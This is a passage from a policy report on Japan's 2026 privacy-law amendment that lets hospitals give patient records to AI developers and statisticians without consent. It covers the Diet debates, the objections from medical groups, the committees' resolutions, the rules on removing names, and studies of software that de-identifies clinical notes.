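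A Cabinet Office official described one way this already happens. Under the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, hospitals must notify patients before passing on their records, so certified operators cannot use the records of anyone who died before the notice went out. If a hospital treated 1,000 people for pancreatic cancer and 400 died before it could notify them, a program trained on the other 600 would have too few examples of the fast-growing tumours that are most important to recognise.

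The exemption would remove the bias that arises when living patients refuse or never answer. It would not directly help with the 400, because the APPI does not cover the dead. The APPI therefore leaves hospitals free, in theory, to share their records, but the official explained that such records go unused because no rules exist for them, and that the Cabinet Office wants to create some.

### Why the PPC sees little risk

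Supporters also need to show that patients lose little when nobody asks for their consent, since consent may be worth seeking even when it is impractical. At the January meeting, the PPC's secretary-general explained the commission's reasoning that the law requires consent for a transfer because the data goes to a business the person knows nothing about. In his view, that concern matters more for some uses than for others. One company may use data to sell things to a particular person, or to assess people and treat some of them worse, while another may analyse a large body of data only to find general tendencies. He argued that the law should regulate these two kinds of use according to their risk, and that it need not require the same individual involvement in both.

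He acknowledged that everything then depends on the company keeping to general tendencies. He expected the public notices to make companies accountable, and described the APPI as a minimum for all sectors, with stricter rules possible for particular industries. According to Watanabe's account of the Diet debate, a member of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which leads the government, took up that idea in the lower house and proposed guidelines for medicine and other fields.

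Some commentators compare the exemption to Japanese copyright law. *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* (Ochiai, 2026) mentions Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, a flexible exception that lets AI developers use protected works. The comparison explains the exemption's logic well, because in both cases the developer wants patterns from the whole collection, not any single item. The harm from a leak is different, though, because a patient whose diagnosis leaks from a training set cannot make it private again, while an author whose novel leaks may lose sales.

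The PPC's argument is strongest for harms that come from decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan or a targeted advertisement, because the exemption forbids using the data for such decisions. It applies less to a patient who does not want a company's engineers to read her psychiatric notes. It also depends on the finished model containing nothing about her, a claim that experts disputed in the Diet.

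### Models made in Japan

When the Cabinet approved the bill, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto said that using sensitive personal data without consent was important for developing domestic AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. He presented the bill as balancing this aim with new fines and stronger protection for children's data and facial-recognition data.

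Several government plans already included the idea, and the PPC's January policy reproduces them. In its regulatory reform plan of June 2025, the Cabinet listed it under health and medical care and asked the PPC to reconsider consent for data used only to obtain general results. The national AI plan of December 2025, which presents "trustworthy AI" in its subtitle as the route to Japan's revival, called for an early bill. In June 2026, while the Diet was debating that bill, the Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform's *Report on Promoting Regulatory Reform* (2026) listed new drugs and devices, better care, lower medical costs and a stronger response to the next epidemic among the hoped-for benefits of using patient records and related data.

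Matsumoto's remark was about AI in general, but it also applies to medicine. Japanese doctors write their notes in Japanese, with local abbreviations, and foreign companies have little opportunity to train on them. Japan also has universal health insurance, which the Cabinet Office official told the March hearing gives the country medical data of excellent quality and quantity. However, the exemption is also open to foreign developers. A large American company could train on the same scans as a start-up in Osaka, and would probably have more computing power.

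In the lower house, the LDP, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai voted for the bill. All four accepted the need to promote data use, and asked for detailed rules and effective enforcement in return. The LDP wants to go well beyond this amendment, and its *Proposal for a Structural Shift to an AI-Driven Health and Medical Infrastructure* (2026) calls for thorough use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) across Japan's digital health care systems.

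Industry's support was broad, but business groups had hoped for more. In March, Keidanren complained of "entry regulation", meaning rules that require consent before anyone may access the data. It wants a comprehensive new law on health data that would move Japan to "exit regulation", which controls what users do with the data. The drug makers used the same two terms and asked for a special law for medicine. The statistical exemption gives both groups only part of what they want, since it covers general results but not research that follows individual patients.

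Medical researchers were divided. Miyo and Kazuhiko Ohe, a professor of health data science at Juntendo University, told the March hearing how to make better use of patient records, but they discussed databases, not the exemption. Three months later, two leading professional bodies, the Japanese Medical Science Federation and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics, opposed the bill's approach in a joint statement to the PPC's chair, *Opinion Expressing Concern about the Statistics and AI Exception* (2026). The federation acknowledged that the bill was meant to promote the use of data, but saw serious problems for privacy.

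### What developers could do with the records

Matsumoto, a former emergency doctor, gave the Diet the example of scans that track pancreatic cancer over time. A program could compare earlier scans of people who later developed the disease with scans of people who did not, and learn which faint changes come first. Developers would need many scans from many hospitals, because each hospital sees few such patients, and the exemption would make it easier for hospitals to contribute. Matsumoto pointed out that developers would not need the patients' names.

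The exemption could help more with images and genomes than with other kinds of data. The Cabinet Office official explained that some images identify the patient by the body part they show, and that processing a genome to hide whose it is may remove what makes it useful. Both are therefore poorly suited to a system based on pseudonymised or anonymised records. The Japan Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association's *Towards Promoting the Use of Health and Medical Data* (May 2026) named genomes and images as the data that drug discovery needs most. Under the exemption, a hospital could in principle provide a whole genome for training a general model, which joint use of pseudonymised data does not allow.

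Supporters also see value in doctors' free-text notes. Keidanren's members told it that access to these notes would help AI development, improve care and reduce paperwork. The notes often explain why a doctor chose a drug or suspected a disease, which a table of test results does not show. They are hard to pseudonymise, and in February 2026 a group of experts discussed using AI to do it, according to the Cabinet Office's *First Meeting on Pseudonymising Medical Information* (2026). One view at the meeting was that the government would find it hard to set a number of test records or supply a standard test set, because every hospital writes its notes differently. The exemption would spare a hospital most of the work of pseudonymising its notes.

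For rare diseases, the gain comes from keeping details that anonymisation removes. At the March hearing, drug makers gave the example of developing a treatment for a rare cancer. Much of the information they need is missing from the standard documents that hospitals share and from public databases. Some of it is easy to export from patients' electronic records. Other items are hard to extract, but hospital staff have already entered some of them in cancer registries. Under the exemption, a company could receive records with the exact diagnosis and unusual test values intact, and use them to calculate how such patients usually fare or to train a model.

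Many medical questions can be answered only by joining records from several places. Keidanren wants to follow the whole "patient journey" through treatments, test results, scans and outcomes. The drug makers add that some side effects, such as cancer, appear only after many years, and that studying inherited disease may require linking parents' records with their children's. According to the association's March 2026 slides, the records are now spread across the state, prefectures, municipalities, schools and hospitals.

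The exemption removes the need for consent at each of these sources but does not provide a way to match their records. Japan has no common patient number for research across all these records, though the Cabinet Office is considering one. Until one exists, a developer would have to match people by name and date of birth. A company could argue that this makes those details necessary, but it is uncertain whether the PPC will allow such matching.

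The benefit would be uneven across several collections that speakers described in January and March. The last column of the table is an assessment based on the terms of the exemption.

| Collection | Contents and source | Likely effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| J-DREAMS, a national diabetes database | Tests, prescriptions and doctors' entries, taken directly from electronic records | Large: its operators could supply a company that is training a general model |
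| Research data held by the health ministry and the public funding agency | Data from people who agreed to further use, often without clear mention of industry | Large, where unclear consent is the only obstacle |
| Hospital cancer registries | Details of each cancer, entered by hospital staff | Uncertain, because separate rules on cancer registration also matter |
| Records under the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act | About 6.5 million records from hospitals that chose to take part | Small for the collection itself, but developers could approach the same hospitals directly |
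| Surgical materials databank | Devices used in operations, scanned in the operating theatre | Small, because the difficulty lies in recording the data |

Miyo's institute runs the J-DREAMS registry with the Japan Diabetes Society. The health ministry's guidelines on joint use leave out registries run by learned societies, but the exemption makes no such distinction. Well-organised registries such as J-DREAMS may therefore be among the first where companies try to use it.

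### Electronic records by 2030

Paper records are of little use to AI developers, even if the privacy law lets them use the data. On 5 December 2025, the Diet separately amended the Medical Care Act and related laws, aiming for about 100% of medical institutions to use electronic records by 31 December 2030. That deadline is more than two years after the latest date on which the exemption can take effect, so for a time developers may be allowed to use records that some clinics have not yet digitised.

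The reform also supports a national service for exchanging parts of these records. Hospitals will share three kinds of document (referral letters, discharge summaries and health check reports) and six categories of information, including diagnoses and test results. The health ministry began trials in February 2025 and was running them in ten regions by March 2026. It planned to start the service nationwide in January 2027 and to open a database for research and other secondary uses in the 2028 fiscal year.

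Ohe's testimony shows that a developer would still lack important data. The service covers 43 laboratory tests but not thyroid hormone, the most important result for a patient with an overactive thyroid. It covers 26 of the 40 blood tests that J-DREAMS collects. It also lacks height, weight, blood pressure and smoking habits, which matter for research on diabetes and many other conditions. Ohe thinks that adding all laboratory tests would cost little because the technical system already exists. Weight and smoking are harder to add because doctors tend to mention them somewhere in their notes.

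Records also need to last. The head of the national federation of cancer patient groups told the same hearing that hospitals don't have to keep most kinds of record for more than about five years. Children treated for cancer may develop heart damage, infertility or a second cancer decades later. He was asking for records that would help doctors treat these patients, but once hospitals destroy records, developers can't use them to train AI to predict late effects either.

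### The work of making records usable

J-DREAMS offers the clearest evidence that data is often missing because doctors didn't record it, not because patients didn't consent to share it. When doctors wrote free-text notes, they specified type 1 or type 2 diabetes in only about 30% of records. After the project introduced templates with set fields, they did so in about 95%. They also began to record smoking and family history, which had rarely appeared before. A company that received the old notes under the exemption would have had a large dataset that lacked even the type of diabetes for most patients.

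However, Ohe warned that filling in templates during a short appointment is a heavy burden on doctors. He would prefer a national service that uses generative AI to extract the important facts from ordinary notes and return them to the hospital in a standard form. Installing a separate system in every hospital would be expensive, and each would soon be out of date. He also proposed dividing hospitals into those that supply a basic set of data and research hospitals that can meet more detailed requests.

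For the March hearing, a policy institute compared Japan's plans with the European Health Data Space, the EU's law on sharing health records. The EU defines common formats for data as it enters a record system and requires those systems to be certified. According to the institute, Japan has been trying to tidy up the data after collecting it. Keidanren also called slow standardisation a bottleneck and wants rewards for hospitals and software suppliers that adopt common formats.

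Miyo's example from the operating theatre suggests that hospitals will do this work if they benefit from it directly. Staff in some hospitals still cut labels from the packaging of surgical devices and stick them on sheets of paper for billing. At Osaka University, a scanner reads the packaging as staff throw it away. This saves labour and lets the hospital recover charges that it used to miss, and the scans also supply a databank for device developers. The exemption offers hospitals no comparable benefit, because they do the preparation work for a model that goes to the company, unless their contract says otherwise.

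### Hospitals that say no and products that need approval

The exemption allows hospitals to provide records but does not require them to. Supplying data under the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act is also voluntary, and the Cabinet Office heard complaints that hospitals have little incentive to take part. A hospital considering the exemption would have to weigh its doctors' duty of confidentiality case by case and think about its reputation if patients read the public notice. Miyo asked for a system to protect hospitals from liability when they supply data.

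This could replace the bias caused by patients refusing with a bias caused by hospitals refusing, since a hospital that refuses withholds the records of all its patients. Large teaching hospitals with good computer systems and their own lawyers would probably take part first. A program trained mainly on their patients might work less well in a rural clinic with older equipment. Keidanren proposes making the supply of data compulsory in principle, at least where public money pays for care. The Cabinet Office is considering whether to require some institutions to provide data and, if that needs new legislation, plans to submit a bill to the next ordinary session of the Diet.

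A finished program that counts as a medical device needs approval under the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, and Ochiai notes that adoption depends heavily on whether public health insurance pays for it. Japan has introduced a two-step approval process that lets makers keep improving their software after launch, and the 2026 revision of insurance fees named promoting AI as a priority. But under the Medical Practitioners Act, only doctors may make diagnoses. Municipal cancer screening still requires two doctors to read each image, and officials are discussing whether AI could take over part of that work. More training data may improve a program without changing any of these conditions.

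Another reason clinical trials across several hospitals are slow is that few use a single ethics board for all the sites. The share was only about 1.3% in a 2025 survey that Ochiai cites. New rules set targets of 30% within three years of taking effect and 80% within eight.

Even some who welcomed wider data use wondered how much demand there would be. At the January meeting, the government gave three examples of projects that its certification scheme for state data might support. Mieko Tanno, from an association of consumer advisers, backed the scheme but had expected a longer list. She said people had long blamed the privacy law for holding back the use of data, and it would be awkward if that obstacle were removed and few plans appeared. A lawyer on the panel had also noticed how hard officials had worked to find demand, and urged public bodies to publicise what data they hold instead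 of waiting for applications.

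## The case against, and the compromise in the Diet

Most of the doctors' organisations that objected to the exemption support research on patient records, including research by companies. They object because a company could receive the records with names attached and without being vetted first, and the patient might never know. They fear that patients who hear about this will trust their doctors less.

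### Why patients might tell their doctors less

A patient tells a doctor about heavy drinking, an abortion or a stay in a psychiatric ward because the doctor may need to know about it to treat her safely. Under the exemption, the hospital could pass a record of that conversation to a company that has no part in her care, and she could not normally stop it. To be certain that no company saw the information, she would have to keep it from the doctor. Her treatment might then suffer, and developers who later trained on her record would be using inaccurate data.

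The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions (Min-iren), a network of hospitals and clinics, made this argument three days after the Diet passed the bill. In *Expressing Strong Concern about the Amended Privacy Law* (2026), it warned that a loss of trust could affect whether people see a doctor, accept treatment or take part in research. It added that genetic information also affects a patient's family. Its warning about scoring people for jobs, insurance and loans is less convincing as a criticism of the exemption, because the exemption forbids that use. That warning applies to companies that break the rules.

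The Japan Medical Association (JMA), the country's main doctors' organisation, compared the exemption with the rules for doctors. Under the national online system for checking health insurance, a doctor must confirm a patient's identity and get her consent before viewing her past medical information, even to improve her treatment. The JMA found it hard to accept a looser rule for companies developing products. Supporters can answer that these companies want only general patterns, though their staff might still be able to read a patient's file.

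There is little direct evidence that patients would withhold information. In their June statement to the PPC's chair, the Japanese Medical Science Federation and the Japan Association for Medical Informatics cited Australia's My Health Record in 2019 and Britain's National Health Service in 2021 as cases where neglecting public trust had slowed the use of data. Many people in both countries opted out of sharing their records, but this does not show that they hid illnesses from their doctors. The JMA cited a Japanese case in which officials had linked some people's insurance details to the wrong person. It considers the resulting distrust the biggest obstacle to the spread of the new digital insurance card.

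Some of the JMA's own figures are more reassuring. Its affiliate J-MIMO is a certified operator under the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. By August 2025 it had collected electronic records on about 2.25 million people, and only about 0.1% of patients had opted out. Patients may have trusted the system, or few may have read the notice. J-MIMO anonymises the data and reviews each request to use it, so patients might react differently to the exemption.

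The figure also weakens an argument for the exemption. Keidanren had warned that even an opt-out could bias the data, but if only one patient in a thousand refuses, refusals will usually bias it very little. At that rate, the government could have given patients a right to refuse with little burden on developers, though hospitals would still have had to notify people.

### What the JMA called "extremely dangerous"

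While the upper house was considering the bill, the magazine FACTA reported in *A Change for the Worse in the Privacy Law* (2026) that the JMA had called the plan "extremely dangerous". The JMA used those words in an opinion on the PPC's February 2025 proposal. The opinion is dated 14 March 2025, more than a year before the Cabinet approved the bill. JMA board member Kimiyuki Nagashima later attached it to *The Japan Medical Association's Views on the Use of Medical and Related Information* (2025), a set of slides for a Cabinet Office study group.

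The JMA considered one part of the proposal extremely dangerous. It objected to letting businesses receive sensitive information based on a public notice alone, because it said some of them do not properly understand privacy or security. "Alone" was an exaggeration, since the PPC had also proposed an agreement between the parties and limits on use, which the JMA mentions in the same paragraph.

It was more convincing when it asked who would confirm that a finished statistic no longer corresponded to any individual, and who would be responsible if it still did. The Act does not require an independent check before a transfer. The hospital and the company make their own judgment, and the PPC can investigate afterwards.

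The JMA also called it extremely regrettable that the PPC had published its proposal before discussing it with the people affected. The PPC's *Summary of Opinions on the Three-Yearly Review* (2025) lists 22 organisations that had submitted opinions by mid-April that year. They included associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists, the bar federation and several consumer groups, but none was identifiable by name as a patient group. Much of what the Diet later heard about patients' trust therefore came from people speaking on patients' behalf.

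### Objectors who wanted conditions

The JMA was willing to let a public notice replace individual consent if hospitals removed names and someone examined each project. In his September 2025 slides, Nagashima called the PPC's plan a major brake on the secondary use of medical data, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's own care. He proposed a system based on "opt-out or publication", with pseudonymised records, links between databases and strict review.

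J-MIMO already works much like this. Its review committee has 12 members, including doctors, researchers and lawyers, and companies have used its data for projects involving generative AI and health prediction. In *Opinion on the Draft Framework for Using Medical and Related Information* (2025), the JMA asked the government to expand that route by adding data and simplifying procedures. It thought the state should not collect everyone's records in one place because the risk of a large leak was too great. The JMA has an interest in this outcome, because companies that can get records directly from hospitals have less reason to use J-MIMO, but that interest does not make its proposal less safe for patients.

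The two medical research bodies wanted the bill to limit medical institutions to providing only the data a project needs, and to include a requirement in the law itself that recipients keep the data secure. They expected the limit to lead naturally to pseudonymisation. For security, they suggested that the government could certify recipients or require privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing encrypted data.

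They complained that the bill left recipients' security duties to guidelines. This was overstated, because the amended Act applies its general security duty to recipients, as the PPC's October paper confirms. But they were right that the Act provides no way to test whether a company can meet that duty before it receives the records. The hospital has to judge this itself, and the new surcharge can be imposed only after a violation, when patients may already have been harmed.

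The two bodies also feared for cooperation with Europe, warning that Japan could lose the EU's recognition of its privacy law as equivalent and that Japanese medical AI would become less competitive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own rules for statistics and research, which require safeguards such as limiting data to what is necessary. The outcome may depend on how strictly the PPC writes its rules.

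### Objectors who defended consent

Other objectors defended consent as a principle. The Japanese Communist Party did so most plainly when an editorial in its newspaper Akahata, *Providing Data without Consent Is Unacceptable* (2026), called the bill a serious violation of privacy as a basic human right. Min-iren also appealed to a constitutional right to control information about oneself, but said the law should at least require hospitals to make patients unidentifiable.

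The bar federation's *Opinion on the Use of Medical and Related Information* (2026), dated six days after the Diet passed the amendment, concerns a separate government plan to link medical databases. Before the government builds that system, the federation wants a law on patients' rights, which it first outlined in 2012, and a privacy law for medicine that recognises data protection as a fundamental right. The opinion does not judge the exemption, but by the same reasoning, the Diet should have passed those two laws before making it easier to share patient records.

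Shodanren, the national federation of consumer organisations, had several objections, including the weakening of consent. According to a briefing by Ryo Koriyama's office, it complained in April 2026 that the surcharge would not cover careless security, the cause of many leaks. It had also wanted consumer groups to be able to sue. Shodanren therefore thought patients were losing control over their data without gaining an effective remedy.

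### The lower house debate in May

Lower house members of the Constitutional Democratic Party and Komeito had formed an opposition party, the Centrist Reform Alliance, earlier in the year. On 12 May, one of its members asked the government in a lower house special committee whether the state, a company or a sole trader could receive unpublished medical histories, with names and addresses, without the patient's consent. The government said yes, provided the recipient used them only to make statistics or qualifying AI models. Watanabe, in *Report on the Enactment of the Amended Privacy Law* (2026), describes this as the central issue of the debate.

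The debate then turned to safeguards. The Alliance wanted pseudonymisation to be the rule for medical records and asked the government to promote privacy-enhancing technologies. It also objected that the exemption let ordinary companies handle data that another law reserved for certified operators. The government did not want to require certification, because that would restrict who could use the exemption and discourage the data sharing the exemption was meant to promote.

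At the expert hearing on 14 May, the committee discussed whether AI training removes personal information. Speakers at this hearing and the later one in the upper house warned that training a large general-purpose model does not anonymise the data. The government considered the risk of re-identification extremely low. On 15 May, Sachiko Sakamaki reported in *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill* (2026) that ruling-party members were defending the changes as a boost for data-driven businesses.

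Some members worried more about foreign companies. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, the Democratic Party for the People and the nationalist party Sanseito raised the possibility that companies connected to foreign intelligence services would obtain Japanese data. The government replied that the rules on overseas transfers were unchanged, and it had no plans to restrict access for companies from countries that do not give Japan similar access.

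The committee approved the bill on 21 May, and the full house passed it on 26 May. The LDP, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai supported it. The Centrist Reform Alliance opposed it because of the risk to sensitive information, especially medical records, and Sanseito opposed it over digital sovereignty and economic security. In another committee on 27 May, the Alliance's Akira Nagatsuma accused Digital Minister Matsumoto of doing whatever businesses told him.

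### The upper house hearing

Koriyama, a Constitutional Democrat, questioned the bill in the full upper house on 12 June. His office's briefing set out four demands:

- The PPC should report its draft rules on the exemption to the Diet before they take effect, so that members can examine them.
- The law should require providers to remove names and addresses, limit the data they hand over and prevent re-identification.
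- Patients should receive individual notice and be able to refuse.
- Medical data should have extra protection, including advance certification of recipients, audits and a duty of confidentiality backed by penalties.

A special committee began its questions on 17 June and heard four experts two days later. Akahata, the newspaper of a party that opposed the bill, named all four in *Concerns Voiced over the "Statistical Exception"* (2026) but gave much more space to the two critics than to the other two.

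| Witness | Position | Argument, as Akahata reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomohiro Kuroda | Professor at Kyoto University Hospital | The exemption has no benefit, makes the system less safe and could cause distrust at home and abroad |
| Chisako Gono | Secretary-general of Shodanren | The bill weakens consent and leaves out lawsuits by consumer groups, which greatly damages individual rights |
| Tomoya Ishikawa | Lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi | Fines and surcharges do not discourage companies from legitimate activity |
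| Tatsuhiko Inatani | Professor at Kyoto University | He supported the bill but said that data sharing needs a foundation of trust |

Kuroda's evidence was the most awkward for supporters because he said his hospital would be too scared to provide patient data under the exemption. Developers are likely to depend at first on large teaching hospitals like his, so they will have fewer records if other hospitals share his view. Kuroda may see little benefit in the exemption because university hospitals can already share data for academic research. A smaller hospital without that option might judge the exemption differently, but it would have fewer staff to check the company.

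Gono's evidence was mainly about consumers. She described complaints about shops that would not say whether their self-service tills collected customers' facial data. When a Communist member asked why the bill lacked stronger remedies, she blamed a system that puts the economy first. Ishikawa's answer supported part of her case, because fear of discouraging business is a common argument against tougher penalties.

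On 7 July, the day before the committee voted, the legal scholar Joji Shishido (2026) observed in *Opinion at the 14th Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council* that many criticisms were really about how companies train AI and use it afterwards. He recommended controls at suitable points in that process. His proposal addresses fears about what a model might reveal or how someone might use it well, but it does not answer Kuroda or the JMA, whose concern begins when the hospital hands over the records.

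### The defeated amendment and the final votes

On 8 July, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze, a small group from Okinawa, proposed removing sensitive personal information from the exemption. The committee rejected their amendment and approved the government's bill.

Since nearly everything in a patient's file counts as sensitive, the amendment would have excluded almost all patient records from the exemption, probably including pseudonymised ones. Medical AI developers would have gained almost nothing and would have continued to rely on consent, joint use or the certified operators.

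The amendment to exclude sensitive data went further than the two medical research bodies had asked. Both their requests and Koriyama's four demands would have allowed hospitals to share records under stricter conditions. Excluding sensitive data is simpler to write into law and easier to enforce, but it gave members who wanted both medical AI and pseudonymisation little reason to support the amendment.

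The four parties that had supported the bill in the lower house also voted for it in the upper house committee. The Communists, the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and Okinawa no Kaze voted against it, according to Akahata's report on the committee vote (2026). The full house passed the bill on 10 July. In *Opening the Way to Violations of Personal Information* (2026), Akahata lists the same parties on each side and adds Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party to the opponents.

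### The two supplementary resolutions

Each committee also attached a 14-point supplementary resolution stating how it wants the government to apply the law. Opponents who could not stop the exemption could still try to influence the rules through these resolutions. The Centrist Reform Alliance, which had voted against the bill, was one of five parties that proposed the lower house resolution. Seven groups proposed the upper house resolution, and some of them must also have opposed the bill, because only four parties voted for it in committee.

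The resolutions follow the same order and share much of their wording. The table shows the main differences on AI and sensitive data.

| Subject | Lower house committee, 21 May | Upper house committee, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "making statistics" | Avoid a restrictive reading that would narrow the exemption in practice | Interpret the term properly, taking account of foreign laws such as the GDPR |
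| Re-identification | Ensure that nobody can identify a person by matching the data with other information | Do the same, and consider the risk that AI models will identify people or infer sensitive facts |
| Public notices | The PPC should keep track of them and publish information | The PPC should monitor them, including those of foreign companies, and demand reports where needed |
| Sensitive data | Businesses should keep it secure and supervise contractors thoroughly | The PPC should make it a priority for supervision, and guidelines should explain the links with doctors' confidentiality and research ethics |
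| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | Also study the technologies and promote their use |

Watanabe considers the upper house version more developed, and traces its point about AI models to the experts' warning that training is not anonymisation. The emphasis also changed, though he does not stress this. The lower house committee told the PPC not to interpret the exemption too narrowly, but the upper house committee left that instruction out. It also asked for individuals' rights to be protected, where the lower house committee had mentioned only the risk of discouraging research and business. The PPC could cite the lower house version to justify a broad exemption or the upper house version to justify a more cautious one.

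The upper house committee was stricter on only some points. Its paragraph on sensitive data asked for closer supervision by the PPC but left out the lower house committee's explicit call for thorough security and control of contractors. Neither committee asked for individual notice to patients or a right to refuse. Both wanted measures against re-identification, but neither said that hospitals must remove names before handing over records.

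The remaining points cover the wider amendment. Both committees asked the PPC to consult widely on its rules, protect children's interests and supervise businesses that sell lists of personal data. They also asked the government to keep studying profiling, the use of data to infer things about a person, and to keep considering whether to let consumer groups sue. Both wanted more staff and money for the PPC, which will police the exemption.

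The resolutions are not legally binding. The PPC could lawfully ignore them, and a patient could not sue a hospital for failing to follow them. Watanabe still advises companies to treat them as a preview of the detailed rules. He describes them as a way to move safeguards that didn't make it into the statute into resolutions, rules and guidelines. But the resolutions only call for the PPC to supervise the use of patient records, which the defeated amendment would have kept out of the exemption.

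The PPC's October draft includes one measure that matches the committees' requests, which would require recipients to prevent anyone from restoring the original data. The government had already promised such a rule during the debate, so the resolutions may have had little effect on it. The revised medical guidelines will be a better test of the resolutions' influence, since only the upper house committee asked for them. If the guidelines are late or vague, the Diet can press the government, but it would need to pass another law to force a change.

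## Must names be removed before records leave the hospital?

The Japan Medical Association, Min-iren, Ryo Koriyama and the Centrist Reform Alliance disagreed about much else, but all wanted hospitals to remove names from patient records before companies received them. In the lower house, Alliance members repeatedly asked for hospitals to remove names and addresses first. According to Watanabe's account of the debate, Digital Minister Matsumoto accepted that deletion is easy in structured data, where each kind of information has its own field. But hospitals also hold much unstructured data, such as doctors' notes, and he argued that requiring them to clean all of it in advance would burden them too heavily. The government relied on a narrower rule, the necessity condition.

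### The necessity condition

Under Article 30-2(5), a hospital may provide data only if the recipient needs the data to make statistics or a qualifying AI model. The government told the Diet that a hospital fails this condition if it carelessly hands over names that the project clearly does not need and that the hospital could easily delete. The hospital would then lose the exemption, and providing the records without consent would breach Article 27. So under the amended law, whether a hospital must delete names depends on the project.

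In Matsumoto's example of pancreatic cancer scans, training a program on changes over time requires linking a patient's 2021 scan to her 2023 scan and recording which came first. The program doesn't need her identity, so the hospital can replace her name with the same code on both scans, and the training works just as well. Matsumoto said he would ask hospitals to delete such clearly unneeded details beforehand.

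He had chosen an easy case, because a company matching scans from different hospitals might well need her name.

Under the three-part test in the PPC's October paper, the hospital has to leave data out only if they are high-risk, unneeded and not technically difficult to delete. All three conditions must be met. The table applies the test to the pancreatic cancer project. The last column is this report's assessment, because the PPC has not yet ruled on items like these.

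| Item | Does the project need it? | Is it hard to delete? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name in the scan file's data fields | No | No | The hospital must delete it |
| Chart number | Only to show which scans belong together | No | The hospital should replace it with a code |
| Name visible in the picture itself | No | Sometimes | Depends on the hospital's software |
| Dates of the scans | The order and spacing, but perhaps not the calendar dates | No | Uncertain |
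| Daughter's name and workplace in a doctor's note | No | Often | May stay if the hospital has no workable way to find it |

Two of the three parts are unclear. A telephone number reveals little by itself, but a lot when it appears beside a cancer diagnosis. If the PPC judges each item separately, a hospital could argue that names and telephone numbers are low-risk. Judging the record as a whole would make more sense, and almost any direct identifier in a patient's file would then carry a high risk.

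Removing names can also be a burden without posing any "technical difficulty." Anyone can read a note and cross out a name, but at two minutes each, 50,000 notes would take one person about a year. Taken literally, the PPC's wording would not excuse the hospital from this work, however tedious or expensive. Matsumoto's argument suggests that the expense should count. The PPC plans to explain in its guidelines when a recipient "needs" data, and hospitals will also want it to explain whether cost counts.

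The government also plans rules that would make companies delete unneeded items as they find them. This would shorten the time companies keep names, but it would not help a patient who mainly objects to company staff being able to read her file at all.

Watanabe expects the rules and guidelines to go further and steer hospitals towards deletion, pseudonymisation or privacy-enhancing technologies before any transfer. He sees the same approach in the PPC's 2023 warning to OpenAI, and advises companies to design projects that never require them to handle raw records. That advice is prudent, but it goes beyond the October draft, which contains no general requirement to pseudonymise.

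### Testing the burden argument

Matsumoto's distinction between structured data and free text weakens his case against a general rule. If names are easy to delete from structured data, the Diet could have required it there and left free text to the necessity condition. Hospitals would have had little extra work, and companies would have lost nothing they needed, as long as the rule allowed exceptions for projects that need names.

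Free text is harder, but the government had already approved a way to handle it. On 16 April 2026, nine days after the Cabinet approved the bill, a Cabinet Office panel published its *Report of the Meeting on Pseudonymising Medical Information* (2026) for operators certified under the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. The panel agreed that notes are difficult because doctors write in many styles and identifying details have no fixed place or wording. It advised operators to consider first whether they could extract only the test values and dates they need. If they need the text, they may pseudonymise it with AI, without anyone reading every record. The Cabinet Office confirmed this the same day in a notice to the operators.

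The panel's example of an acceptable method begins with a trial. The operator runs the AI on a batch of test records, and staff check by eye the names it replaced and the passages it classed as doubtful or safe. Outside experts in fields such as privacy or medicine also assess the process. In regular use, the AI replaces real names and insurance numbers with invented ones and sends doubtful passages to a person. If a researcher later finds a patient's real identity, the researcher must immediately stop using that patient's data and tell the operator, which corrects the record and improves the system.

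A participant in the panel's first meeting had suggested that replacing names with invented ones would be safer than just deleting them. This is probably because software always misses a few names, and a missed name is harder to spot among invented names than in a note full of blanks. Tomohiro Kuroda, who later criticised the exemption at the upper house hearing, sat on this panel.

The method is strong evidence that removing names from free text is practical in some settings, but it does not prove that a small hospital could manage it. The guidelines expect a certified operator to collect data on about a million people a year within three years of starting, so it can spread the cost of software, testing and outside experts in a way that a 100-bed hospital cannot. The method also had no track record when the panel met, because as of February 2026 nobody had used pseudonymised records under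 that Act.

The panel accepted partial checking because the data has other protections. The state certifies each user, the law forbids users to identify anyone, they work only in a secure environment, and a committee reviews any results they want to take out. A company using the statistical exemption needs no certification and may receive the records on its own computers. Japan therefore expects names to be removed when a vetted company receives the records, but has no such general rule for unvetted companies. The government explains that the exemption permits only general results, which limits how a company may use the names but does not explain why it should have them.

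A developer that wants 50,000 notes could also relieve the hospital of this burden by paying for the software and for staff to check its output, as long as the software runs and the staff work inside the hospital. The hospital and developer already have to make a written agreement, and the exemption does not prohibit them from including this arrangement.

### How well software finds names

A program that removes names well in one hospital may do badly in another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a test of open-source software for clinical notes, cites the case of a neural network trained on i2b2, a widely used collection of annotated American hospital notes. On nursing notes from another American source, the network found 39% of the names, while much simpler tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. The developers of trained tools therefore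 advise hospitals to test them on their own notes first.

Newer language models have done better. In *Deidentifying Medical Documents with Local, Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (2025), Isabella Wiest and colleagues tested several open models on 250 clinical letters. The best removed about 99% of the characters that carried identifying information, and wrongly removed about 2% of the others. Counting characters slightly overstates how well the software protects patients, since a missed surname may be only a few characters long and still reveal who the patient is. Wrongly deleting a drug name or diagnosis can also distort what a company's model later learns from the records. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) is about this loss of clinical information.

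Wiest and colleagues used models that a hospital can run on its own computers. This restriction matters in practice because the strongest language models are usually online services, and data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending patients' notes to them.

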